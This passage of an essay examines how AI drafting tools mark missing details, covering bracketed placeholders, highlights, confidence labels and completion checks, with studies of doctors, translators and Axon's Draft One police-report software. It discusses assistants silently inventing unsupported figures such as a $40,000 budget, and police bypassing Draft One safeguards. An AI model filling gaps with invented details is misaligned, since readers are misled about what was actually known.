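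Unlike these answers, an email to a client is something somebody has to finish and send. The consultant doesn't need a green background on the start date, which is in the notes, and has to remove all the colour before sending. Colouring every phrase makes more sense in a long report that a reviewer will study before anyone edits it.

### From a mark to a next step

A coloured figure alerts the consultant to a problem but doesn't show how to solve it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to think aloud as they read long AI-written answers, highlight whatever they doubted and explain what they might do about it. Some highlighted a single date and others a whole passage. Some doubted the relation between two statements, as when one participant asked how an object observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968. Participants distrusted exact dates and figures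 as well as vague wording. At times they could not tell whether they doubted a passage.

Participants planned to handle different kinds of doubt differently. They would search the web for a name or a date, and ask the model to explain an unclear statement. They would often let a minor point go if checking it took too much effort. They did not want every warning at once, and several asked to see the most doubtful parts first and open the details only when they needed them.

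Mei and colleagues built these requests into a program, also called U-Lens. It turns each doubtful passage into what they call an inspection target, highlighting it in the text and adding it to a ranked list beside the text. Clicking a target opens a card that explains the concern, suggests an action and may estimate the effort. Readers can raise the threshold to see fewer targets, or tell the program how well they know the subject to get simpler or more technical explanations.

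The same card could improve a marked gap. For the budget, it might explain that the notes record an agreement but no amount, and suggest the signed quotation as the quickest place to look. The actions U-Lens suggests, such as searching for sources, asking the same model again or comparing it with another, are meant for readers of encyclopaedic answers. They would not recover a figure that two people said aloud in a meeting. A drafting tool also needs to suggest asking somebody who was there, and it could write the message for the consultant to send.

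### What marks imply about the rest of the text

Marks also affect how people read the unmarked text. A consultant who sees one bracket in an email may assume the assistant has verified everything else. If so, marks can do harm when the software places them poorly.

The figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough calculation. If a reviewer catches half of all errors in a text without marks, 9.3 of the 18.6 errors in 100 details get through. Now suppose software marks the 20 most doubtful details, and the reviewer catches every marked error but only a tenth of the others, because the unmarked text looks safe.

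| Who ranks the details | Errors left unmarked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no marks) | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| The add-on | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| The model's stated confidence in the whole answer | 13.1 | 11.8 |

The add-on's marks slightly reduce the number of missed errors, while marks based on stated confidence lead to more missed errors than no marks at all. The two catch rates are assumptions. If the reviewer still caught half of the unmarked errors, even marks based on stated confidence would help, and about 6.6 errors would get through.

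Links to sources can create a similar false impression. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) showed participants an answer that swapped the years of two films in which Beyoncé appeared. In one version, numbers after each film pointed to the source sentences that gave the correct years. Participants trusted the system more when it showed such numbers. Their added trust may be reasonable, because the numbers make the mistake easier to find, but a reader who doesn't follow them sees a wrong year that appears to have a source.

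A tool can reduce this risk by stating what it checked. A line above the draft might read "Names, dates and amounts checked against the meeting notes; tax rate not checked." Newsrooms go further and mark an odd detail with "CQ" once somebody has confirmed it. Software could add a similar mark to any figure it finds in the notes, but it would also need to check what the figure refers to. Otherwise it would have confirmed 20 December as the date Reed Thomas bought the car, simply because that date appears in the notes.

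A bracket also implies that something belongs in it. If the assistant writes "less the agreed discount of [amount]", the consultant may try to remember a discount that nobody offered. The email now claims that a discount was agreed, even though the amount is blank. In a neutral version, the assistant asks whether there was a discount before asking how much it was.

Placeholders that suggest an answer are most dangerous in statements of fact for a court. Lauritsen and Westermann discuss an online form that people in Washington State use to apply for a court order against domestic violence. Applicants give a long account in their own words, and Lauritsen and Westermann propose a chatbot to help compose it. They warn that such a system must avoid being too suggestive, and that critics may accuse it of "coaching the witness". The placeholder [describe your injuries] would imply that a good statement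 includes injuries. "Were you physically hurt? If not, leave this out" collects the same information without presupposing the answer. A tool should also let the user delete a placeholder as easily as fill it.

### Completion checks and leftover placeholders

In August 2023, *The Columbus Dispatch* published an AI-written report of a high-school soccer match in which Worthington Christian beat Westerville North 2–1. Where the teams' mascots should have been, the report had the unfilled fields WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT (WGBH, 2023). Gannett, which owned the paper, paused its use of AI for high-school sports. Futurism reported that Gannett had also been testing the system at several other papers, including *The Tennessean*, and that some Gannett papers continued to publish similar stories after the pause.

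The failure was embarrassing but easy to see, and it didn't mislead anyone about a mascot. A system that had guessed "Tigers" might have misinformed readers without anyone noticing. The software could have avoided both the gap and the guess by leaving out the mascots, since "Worthington Christian defeated Westerville North 2–1" is a complete sentence. A template should record which fields are optional and include a shorter version of the sentence for when their data are missing.

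A completion check would also have stopped the story. Checking for double square brackets before publication takes only a line or two of code. The check has to run at the last step the software controls, such as the "send" or "publish" button, since somebody may add or restore a gap while editing. It should also take the user to each gap so that they don't have to search the text. Houston Methodist's three asterisks work this way for doctors' notes, and Axon's police-report software has its own rule for submission.

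If each gap has a 2% chance of being left unfilled, as assumed earlier, an email with twenty gaps has a 33% chance of reaching the client with at least one remaining. A check that caught 99% of the leftover gaps would cut that to about 0.4%. This would weaken one of the main objections to leaving gaps, although the consultant would still have to fill all twenty.

The check needs a mark that never appears in finished text. Single square brackets don't work in many documents because writers also use them for editorial insertions and numbered references. If the software stops every email that contains "[sic]", users will soon learn to click past the warning. Double brackets or a reserved word are safer, and the tool can display them in a more readable form.

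Even a reliable check for marked gaps finds only leftover text that carries the mark. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the British news brand Bristol Live published a Facebook post that ended with a chatbot's note to its user. In the note, the chatbot said it had received no specific instructions and had rewritten the text in a punchier format, and it offered to write alternative headlines. Readers pointed out the note in the comments. A search for bracketed placeholders would have missed it because it contained no brackets. Putting questions or a list of open items directly below a draft creates a similar risk, since a user can easily copy them along with the draft. A tool can avoid this by showing the draft in a separate panel, with a copy button that takes only the draft.

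A completion check also cannot verify that the replacement is true. A doctor in a hurry could type any word over the three asterisks, and a consultant could replace [agreed budget] with "TBC" or a half-remembered figure. A strict check may encourage this, because inventing something is the fastest way to pass it. Users need a way to pass the check honestly, such as a choice between "not known" and "does not apply", with suitable wording for each. For the budget, "not known" could produce "Please confirm the budget we agreed."

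A more thorough design keeps a record of every gap outside the text. Each entry has a description, a position and a status (open, proposed, confirmed or not applicable). The check can then stop an email that contains a proposed $40,000 even if someone has deleted the brackets, because the figure stays proposed until a person confirms it. However, people can confirm a figure without checking it. The brackets are also still necessary because the record isn't copied when someone pastes the text into another program.

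Some placeholders are meant to reach the final reader. A consultant may send a contract with a blank for the client's signature, or a form with [your company's address] for the client to complete. A check that treats these as mistakes would block a finished document, so the sender needs a way to mark them as intended for the recipient.

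## How well do people review drafts with gaps, highlights or neither?

In the cost comparison, nearly all the loss from a silent guess at the budget came from wrong prices that the consultant failed to notice. The comparison assumed that the consultant would catch half of the wrong prices. Several experiments have measured how well people catch errors in AI-written text, with and without marks. Most tested highlights or labels, and none had people fill in a bracketed placeholder, so their results apply to marked gaps only by analogy.

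### Doctors editing unmarked drafts

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors answer patients' online messages. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) tested how well doctors review these drafts. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area edited AI-written replies to 18 patient messages before sending them. Four of the replies contained serious errors. One had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

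Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error in the AI-drafted replies, and that between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unchanged. At least a fifth of the doctors therefore edited each faulty reply but left the error in, so edits don't guarantee that a draft has been checked. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies on average, and that only one doctor corrected all four.

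If the consultant caught only a third of wrong prices, the silent guess would take an average of 28.4 minutes instead of 21.55. But a consultant who was in the meeting might spot a wrong price more easily than a doctor spots a missing diagnosis. Two of the four medical errors were failures to recognise an emergency, which are closer to unmarked omissions than to invented details. The doctors also knew that no real patient would read the replies. The experiment had no group with marked drafts, so it can't show how much marking would have helped.

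Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, p and d are linked, because reviewers check less carefully when an assistant's guesses are usually right. Better guesses would then reduce the harm by less than the formula predicts.

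Doctors' own reports show how much their checking varies. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, included 141 who use software that writes up their consultations. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. Nearly all of the documentation was corrected by 41% of them, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. Doctors can report only the errors they notice, so the true error rates are probably higher.

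Careful checking can also use up the time that a draft was meant to save. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The cost comparison allowed a minute to repair an email with one wrong figure, but a reply that needs new clinical reasoning is much harder to repair.

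### Biographies with the false parts removed

The closest test of visible gaps is Do and Geyer's main experiment, which used the five versions of AI-written biographies described earlier. The participants, all employees of one company, imagined they were journalists writing about a person they didn't know. Each participant read four biographies, all in the same version. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

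| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1–5) | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Completeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 78% | 58% | 3.45 |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% | 3.39 |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% | 3.61 |
| False parts replaced with [..] | 3.87 | 86% | 59% | 3.07 |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% | 3.43 |

Trust was significantly higher for the last two versions than for the other three. For correct judgements, the only significant differences were between those two versions and the one with the false parts highlighted. The experiment therefore doesn't show that [..] helped people judge statements better than plain text did, although the average was eight points higher with [..].

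Do and Geyer's choice of statements also favoured removal, because every statement came from the original biography. Once the false parts were removed, any statement still in the text was true and any missing one was false. Participants who read that version could answer correctly by checking whether the statement was there, whereas readers of the plain version had to know the answer or look it up. The higher score may therefore mean only that the text was more accurate, not that readers were more alert.

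The result for highlighted errors is harder to explain. The highlights covered exactly the false parts, so a participant who rejected every highlighted statement and accepted the rest would have made no mistakes. Instead, this group was wrong a third of the time. They may have doubted or misunderstood the highlights. They also opened Wikipedia less often than the other groups, perhaps because they thought the system had already checked the text, but that difference was not significant.

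Participants rated the biographies with [..] 0.38 points less complete than the plain ones. The difference was not significant either, but groups of about 30 people are too small to rule out a real drop of that size. Do and Geyer suggest that the ratings might have been lower if participants had known that important information was missing. The participants hardly knew the people in the biographies, while the consultant knows that a confirmation email needs a price.

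Three features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to real drafts. Because the system used human labels, it never removed a true statement or missed a false one. On average, 43% of the facts in each biography were false, which left many gaps in a text of about 150 words. An email with one placeholder would look much less damaged. Most importantly, nobody had to fill in the gaps.

The vague version scored as well as [..] on trust and slightly better on judgements and completeness, which makes it a good choice for an answer that somebody will only read. But its readers gave the lowest ratings for understanding when the system might be wrong, averaging 2.97 out of 5, against 3.69 for those who saw the errors highlighted. This difference was not significant, though you would expect it from wording that hides the gap. Do and Geyer warn that their findings don't apply to high-stakes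 decisions that need human oversight.

### Highlights that show where to check

Mei and colleagues tested whether U-Lens, their program for highlighting and ranking doubtful passages, helps reviewers with little time choose what to check. They asked 18 regular users of AI to check two AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate. Participants had to make exactly five checks per text, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model. They used U-Lens for one text. In the other, every sentence had a label rating its support as low, medium or high. The experiment compared these two kinds of marking and did not include an unmarked text.

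| Average per participant | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Time for each check | 2.7 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Checks spent on passages with no error | 0.13 of 5 | 1.75 of 5 |
| Checks that ended in a correct judgement | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The first three differences were significant and the last was not. With U-Lens, participants made nearly all their checks on passages that contained errors. More than a quarter of those checks still ended in a wrong judgement, so people can investigate a highlighted error and not recognise it.

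Participants disagreed about how the highlights affected their reading. Thirteen said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. Six worried that it fragmented their reading. One admitted not reading the unmarked content very carefully, and another said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. But a third participant, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems outside the highlights.

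Professional translators who correct machine translations do a job much closer to reviewing a draft, because they have the source text beside the translation and must deliver a finished document. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct Italian or Dutch machine translations of English social media posts and medical research summaries. Some translators saw no highlights. Others saw highlights based on edits by three other professionals, on a model trained to find errors, or on the translation system's own uncertainty.

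Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors, such as negated statements or inverted numbers, to test how thoroughly the translators worked. Translators who saw highlights edited 16–20% more of these errors than those who did not. This is the best evidence here that marking doubtful words helps people catch serious mistakes in a text they have to finish. However, only three translators worked with each kind of highlight in each language.

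Most of the translators didn't notice the benefit. They generally said that the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction" because they often didn't mark real mistakes. Even highlights based on other professionals' edits got little praise. A company that relied on user surveys might therefore remove a feature that was catching errors.

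Highlights did not make translators consistently faster. Of those who had used highlights, two-thirds took up to twice as long on medical texts with them as they later did without them, but the same proportion were up to three times as fast with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlighted medical term can require a slow search, whereas an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix. Similarly, a tax rate the AI is unsure of may take longer to check than a closing line takes to reword.

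Sarti and colleagues' data also allow a partial test of whether marks make people neglect the rest of the text. The previous section assumed that a reviewer might catch half the errors in an unmarked text but only a tenth of those outside the marks in a marked one. The test compares how much translators edited the unhighlighted parts of a text with how much other translators edited the same passages without seeing any highlights.

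| Language | Unhighlighted text edited by translators who saw highlights | Same passages edited by translators who saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 6–8% | 11–12% |
| Italian | 8–14% | 3–4% |

The translators into Dutch fit the worry that reviewers neglect unmarked text, but those into Italian edited more in both marked and unmarked text. Fewer edits don't necessarily mean more missed errors, because some edits are matters of taste. With so few translators in each group, personal habits could also explain much of the difference. Still, these results are no reason to assume that every reviewer will skip the unmarked parts.

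### Highlights that show support

A tool can instead highlight the parts of a text that come from its source. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to tag the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them, so that software could show both in colour. They then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to mathematics and reading questions were correct. Each student saw ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, and had at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

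| Answers shown | Average time | Correct answers recognised | Wrong answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62 seconds | 79% | 72% |
| Highlighted | 47 seconds | 84% | 55% |

The highlights made students faster and more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are right much more often than they were in this test. Based on the unrounded figures, highlights improve overall accuracy when the AI is right more than about 75% of the time.

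That calculation treats rejecting a correct answer as being as bad as accepting a wrong one. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the AI has to be correct roughly 97% of the time before the highlights help. The difference is even larger in the consultant's case, because rejecting a correct price wastes a minute and accepting a wrong one causes an hour of trouble.

Highlighted facts can be accurate even when the conclusion drawn from them is wrong. Similarly, if a tool coloured the client's name and the start date in an email because both appear in the notes, the whole email might look checked, including the invented $40,000. A tool that marks supported details should therefore mark unsupported ones at least as clearly.

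### Confidence labels

A label such as "confidence: low" is shorter than an explanation and easy to add to any answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 5,151 American adults who use AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either correct or wrong; one wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day.

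Some participants saw the answer with no indicator. Others saw it with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent version of the label, or icons for the sources. A final group saw the icons together with wording that expressed confidence or doubt. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

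Among people who saw a confidence level, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Warren and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random, so an arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, which suggests that a label can change people's judgment only slightly, whether it misleads them or correctly warns them of an error.

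Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust in the chatbot. This is unsurprising, since an indicator is of little use to someone who already knows whether the answer is correct. The small effect at the first rating, before they knew, is more relevant to drafts, because the consultant has to decide whether to send the email before finding out if the price is right.

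Ratings may understate how often people would check an answer. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on capital cities, described earlier, participants chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants only gave their impressions of an answer. For a doubtful price in an email, a mark beside the figure with a request to check it probably works better than a general label under the email.

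People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, some of whom took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Most preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, but in the large experiment people initially trusted percentages less than plain labels. "Not in the notes" is harder to misread than a percentage or a confidence label, because it states what is wrong with the figure.

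### Does a rough draft invite criticism?

A bracketed placeholder makes an email look unfinished, which might encourage the consultant to read all of it more critically. Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996) tested a similar idea with drawings in *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*. They showed 54 architects three computer-made images of the same architectural object: a standard technical plot, a shaded image and an imitation of a sketch. According to Isenberg's (2006) summary, the sketch appeared to invite more interaction than the other two. A likely reason is that a design looks more open to change in a sketch than in a polished image.

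The architects were comparing images, not searching them for mistakes, and a viewer who wants to change a design may be no better at finding its faults. An unfinished look can also lead viewers to change parts that were already good. The 1996 result is a reason to test the idea on text, but it can't show that brackets make reviewers more careful.

Two recent experiments on AI-written text give mixed evidence on whether people check less polished drafts more closely. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. That fits the idea that a less polished manner invites scrutiny, although they varied the tone and not the finish. In Do and Geyer's experiment, biographies full of gaps marked [..] looked rough, but their readers opened Wikipedia 59% of the time, almost exactly as often as readers of the plain version.

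Researchers could test the idea more directly by giving two groups of reviewers an email with a wrong start date. One group's version would also contain the placeholder [agreed budget], while the other's would give the correct budget. If the first group caught the wrong date more often, the placeholder would be improving the review of the whole draft, but if they caught it less often, it would be drawing attention away from the rest.

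### New numbers for the cost comparison

The experiments give the most information about d, the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong guess. The table applies the measured catch rates to the budget example and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The catch rates come from very different tasks, so the last column shows a plausible range and does not predict how the consultant would perform.

| Source of the catch rate | d | Average cost of the silent guess |
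|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, unmarked replies to patients | 33% | 28.4 minutes |
| The original assumption | 50% | 21.6 minutes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, highlighted wrong answers | 55% | 19.6 minutes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, plain wrong answers | 72% | 12.4 minutes |

The marked gap, at 1.2 minutes, remains far better than the silent guess throughout this range. The guess would take less time only if reviewers had a catch rate above 99.3%, and no group in these experiments came close to that.

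The experiments also give some idea of v, the time needed to check a detail. Students took about a minute to judge a short answer, and users of U-Lens took nearly three minutes to look something up and record a decision. The U-Lens figure is closer to the five minutes assumed for finding a tax rate than to the 12 seconds assumed for a price the consultant may remember. None of the experiments measured repair time, r, separately from other editing.

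These studies don't estimate p, the chance that a guess is right, because the researchers chose how many errors reviewers would see. Four of the 18 replies shown to doctors contained errors, and half the answers in the students' pool were wrong. A real assistant's error rate depends on the model and the kind of missing detail. The studies also didn't measure H, the harm from an error that gets through, although a missed case of ketoacidosis could be far worse than a wrong price for a website.

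The three inputs for a marked gap, f, u and L, remain assumptions because nobody had to fill one. They don't affect the choice for the budget, because even if the consultant always forgot to fill the gap, the time lost would be 11 minutes, less than any figure in the table. They matter more for details that would do moderate harm. If a wrong detail caused five minutes of trouble instead of an hour, and the other inputs stayed the same, the gap would be better only if reviewers left fewer than about 7–18% of such gaps unfilled, depending on the catch rate. Measuring that share would require studying people who have to complete and submit a document, as police officers do with AI-drafted reports.

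The results also weaken the case for marked guesses. The $38,500 from the signed quotation, marked for checking, took only 0.7 minutes, assuming the consultant would catch 95% of errors. If the consultant caught only 72.5%, the share of correct judgements among people using U-Lens, the marked guess would take about 1.4 minutes and leaving a gap would be slightly better. The two options are equal at 78%. A price from one's own meeting is probably easier to check than a fact about a stranger, so the marked guess may still be the better choice if the consultant actually checks it.

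## What happened when police reports were drafted with [INSERT] prompts?

Some American police officers already fill in marked gaps in AI-drafted reports in their daily work. In spring 2024, the body camera maker Axon announced Draft One, a tool that transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a first-person report for the officer to correct, complete and sign. Axon explains in *A closer look at Draft One* that it instructs the model to write an [INSERT] prompt when a report needs a detail the model lacks, such as a suspect's height. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, learned that the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, had produced more than 3,000 reports with Draft One between December 2024 and March 2025. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes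 a small but growing number of Michigan departments that use AI for this work.

An error can do much more harm in a police report than in the consultant's email. The report is often the only official record of an incident, and Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that it influences pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy.

### Seven prompts in one traffic stop

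In the sample report in Axon's *Study Overview*, Officer John Smith stops a silver Toyota for speeding in a school zone, checks the driver's licence and lets him go with a verbal warning. The draft has about 190 words of narrative and seven prompts.

| What the prompt asks for | Could the audio show it? | What the wording suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Method of speed determination | Only if the officer mentioned it | That he had a method, which is reasonable in a speeding stop |
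| Condition of the licence, or any anomalies | Only if somebody remarked on it | There may be nothing to add |
| Any checks performed on the licence | A radio check, yes; a silent computer search, no | There may be nothing to add, though the draft already mentions "a brief check" |
| Justification for a warning instead of a citation | Only if he explained it aloud | That he had a reason and the report should defend it |
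| Any final instructions or safety advice | Yes | That he may have said more than "slow down" |
| Any additional actions after the warning | Some of them | There may be nothing to add |
| Conclusion, and any steps after the footage ended | No | That the report needs an ending, perhaps with further steps |

The best of the seven prompts is the one for how the officer measured the car's speed. Only he knows whether he used radar or followed the car, and a lawyer who challenges the stop will want to know. However, the draft doesn't include the speed itself or a prompt for it. The officer may add the speed when he explains how he measured it, but a draft with seven prompts can still omit something important without marking the gap.

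The sample may also contain an unmarked guess. It ends with the driver and the officer "departing the scene without further incident", which a transcript can suggest but not confirm. EFF raises the more serious concern that if a report mentions a threatening gesture, a reader can't tell whether the officer saw one or the software inferred it from the audio.

The request for safety advice is harder to defend, because the camera would normally have recorded any advice the officer gave. He might feel that a good report should contain some and add advice he never gave. Similarly, an officer who gave a warning because his shift was ending may think of a better reason when prompted for a justification.

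There is still a case for asking the officer for a reason. Stanley (2024) cites Ferguson's argument that writing down reasons for stops and searches reminds officers of the legal limits on their power, in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union. If the model supplied the reason, the officer would lose that reminder. A prompt such as "[INSERT reason for the warning, or delete if none]" would keep the reminder without implying that a reason must exist.

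Police used written prompts long before AI. In RTI International's podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), former Fairfax County deputy chief Christian Quinn recalls making a checklist for stolen-car reports, at least a tenth of which he believed were false. Patrol officers used it to ask whether the owner could account for the keys, had fallen behind on payments or had recently changed insurance. Those questions also suggested particular answers, but officers could ask the owner on the spot. An officer who finds a prompt in a draft after the driver has left can only answer from memory.

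### How officers can get past a prompt

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software shows an error message when an officer tries to submit a report that still contains an [INSERT] statement. Clicking anywhere inside the brackets selects the whole statement so the officer can type over it.

Axon has described this check as a rule that officers must fill in the blanks, but EFF notes that officers can also quickly delete them. Deletion is often correct, for example when the prompt is about anything unusual on the licence and there was nothing unusual. But a report also passes the check if the officer deletes the prompt about how he measured the speed.

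An officer can delete all seven prompts in the sample and still have a fluent report, because each one stands apart from the sentences around it. If the consultant deletes [agreed budget], however, the email is left with "The budget for the website is", which is obviously incomplete. Draft One could make deletions just as obvious by writing "I determined the vehicle's speed by [INSERT method]", although that wording would be wrong for a detail that may not exist.

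The earlier comparison counted gaps that reach the final reader unfilled, but not gaps that somebody deletes without supplying the detail. If officers wrongly deleted one speed prompt in ten, and each missing answer caused an hour of trouble in court, those deletions would add an average of six minutes to the time lost per gap, which was only 1.2 minutes for the consultant's budget. These figures are assumptions, but they show that gaps can still waste a lot of time even when a completion check prevents leftover placeholders.

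Departments can also require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a draft's words. Replacing a prompt counts towards the total but deleting one doesn't, which gives officers some reason to answer. However, moving words also counts. At the 10% setting, an officer would have to change about 20 words of the sample report, and moving one long sentence might be enough. Departments can instead make the minimum a recommendation, which officers may ignore.

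Another optional safeguard inserts absurd sentences that officers must remove before they can copy or submit the draft. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of trained squirrels. Stanley reports that Axon's chief executive admitted most agencies said they wouldn't use the feature. In Colorado, the Arvada and Westminster police switched it off, while the Frederick and Wheat Ridge departments use it, according to the Denver newspaper Westword.

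The planted sentences test whether an officer has at least skimmed the draft, but they are a poor test of whether the officer would catch a plausible mistake. Anyone can tell that a sentence about a spy squirrel is wrong without comparing the report with the footage. A wrong street name would be a better test, but a department could hardly risk leaving one in a police report.

The software's safeguards don't always work. EFF found that Axon had told the Frederick police about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

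### First drafts and California's SB 524

Until recently, Draft One kept no copy of the model's drafts. A draft disappeared when an officer pasted the text into another company's records system and closed the browser tab. An Axon product manager told a panel that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. A supervisor could see that the finished traffic report gave no method of measuring speed, but couldn't tell whether the draft had lacked an [INSERT] prompt for it or the officer had deleted the prompt.

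EFF wanted the first drafts mainly to see which words came from the software and which from the officer. The drafts would also show how officers handle gaps. The audit trail described in Axon's guide can't replace them. It records who requested a draft and who signed the final acknowledgement, but the guide lists no entry for filling in or deleting a prompt.

Under California's SB 524, as summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, police agencies must now keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies the user and any footage. The draft does not count as the officer's statement. The official report must disclose that AI helped to write it, name the program and carry an officer's signature verifying its accuracy. The governor signed the law on 10 October 2025, and according to GovBuddy's *SB 524*, most California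 laws take effect in the January after they are signed.

None of these duties covers how officers should handle a prompt. But if the first draft contains "[INSERT method of speed determination]", a defence lawyer who obtains both that draft and the final report can check whether the officer answered the prompt, though not whether the answer is true. If the officer didn't answer it, the lawyer can ask why.

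In July 2025 EFF wrote that Draft One could not comply with the bill because it was designed not to keep drafts. Axon's guide now describes a setting that keeps the original, unedited version. The setting is off by default, so a department in a state without such a law can still choose not to keep first drafts. It also doesn't save later versions, so an officer could fill in a prompt and then delete the answer, leaving no record of it.

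Axon may already have better information than its customers about how officers handle [INSERT] prompts. In a notice about another project, Axon (2025) describes using a language model to compare the reports Draft One generates with the final versions officers submit. If the company published how many prompts officers answer, delete or replace with a few uninformative words, it would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence on visible placeholders.

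### Does Draft One save time?

The criminologist Ian Adams says in the RTI podcast that Axon first promoted Draft One with a claim that it would save 82% of report-writing time. In *No man's hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the tool's effect on speed through a preregistered randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department. Officers who used the tool took about as long to write their reports as those who didn't.

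That result is less surprising given the work of completing a draft. If each gap takes a minute, as assumed for the consultant, an officer would spend seven minutes on seven prompts and still have to read and correct the rest. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no time saving in their test. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* quotes the deputy chief explaining that if officers "saw something but didn't say it", it won't be in the camera's audio and they have to add it themselves. Neither test separated time spent on prompts from time spent on other edits, so the prompts may account for most of the lost saving or very little.

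Officers' impressions were more favourable. Adams says in the podcast that about half of those who used the tool in the trial thought it had saved them time. The department decided not to buy it after being quoted a price for Draft One alone equal to about 11% of what it had left after paying its staff. Colorado departments told Westword that the software frees up 30 to 40% of an officer's time, and in October 2026 Axon still claimed on its website that it halves report-writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). Newer versions may well be faster than the one in the trial, but the trial shows why departments should measure the time instead of asking officers to estimate it.

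### Does it improve the reports?

Axon's own study compared 59 reports that officers had written alone with 59 that officers had edited and submitted after using Draft One. The reports in the two groups were similar in length and type of incident. Twenty-four experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated the reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones had involved Draft One. Two experts read each report.

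| Average rating | Officer alone | Draft One, edited by an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. Prompts should improve completeness most, since they show officers what to add, but the difference there was small enough to be due to chance. The experts rated completeness as poor or very poor in 17 of 118 ratings for Draft One and 24 of 118 for officers alone. This would fit with prompts preventing the worst omissions, but it could easily be due to chance too.

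The study also can't isolate what the prompts contributed. The experts saw the reports after officers had filled in or deleted the prompts. Axon did not randomly assign officers to use the tool, so those who chose it may have written better or worse reports anyway. The study doesn't describe any comparison of the reports with the footage either. Without the footage, an expert could notice that a report gave no speed, but not that it left out a witness.

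A 2026 experiment by Adams et al. used reports from a randomised trial, which makes the comparison fairer. They recruited 92 supervisors ranked sergeant or higher, who had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years. The supervisors gave 354 evaluations of 80 reports without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, Draft One had helped to write 20 of the 80.

The supervisors saw no difference in overall quality, but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams estimates that the effect would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Ratings for the AI-assisted reports were lower on all six dimensions in the study, including completeness. When asked to pick out the reports written with AI, the supervisors did no better than chance.

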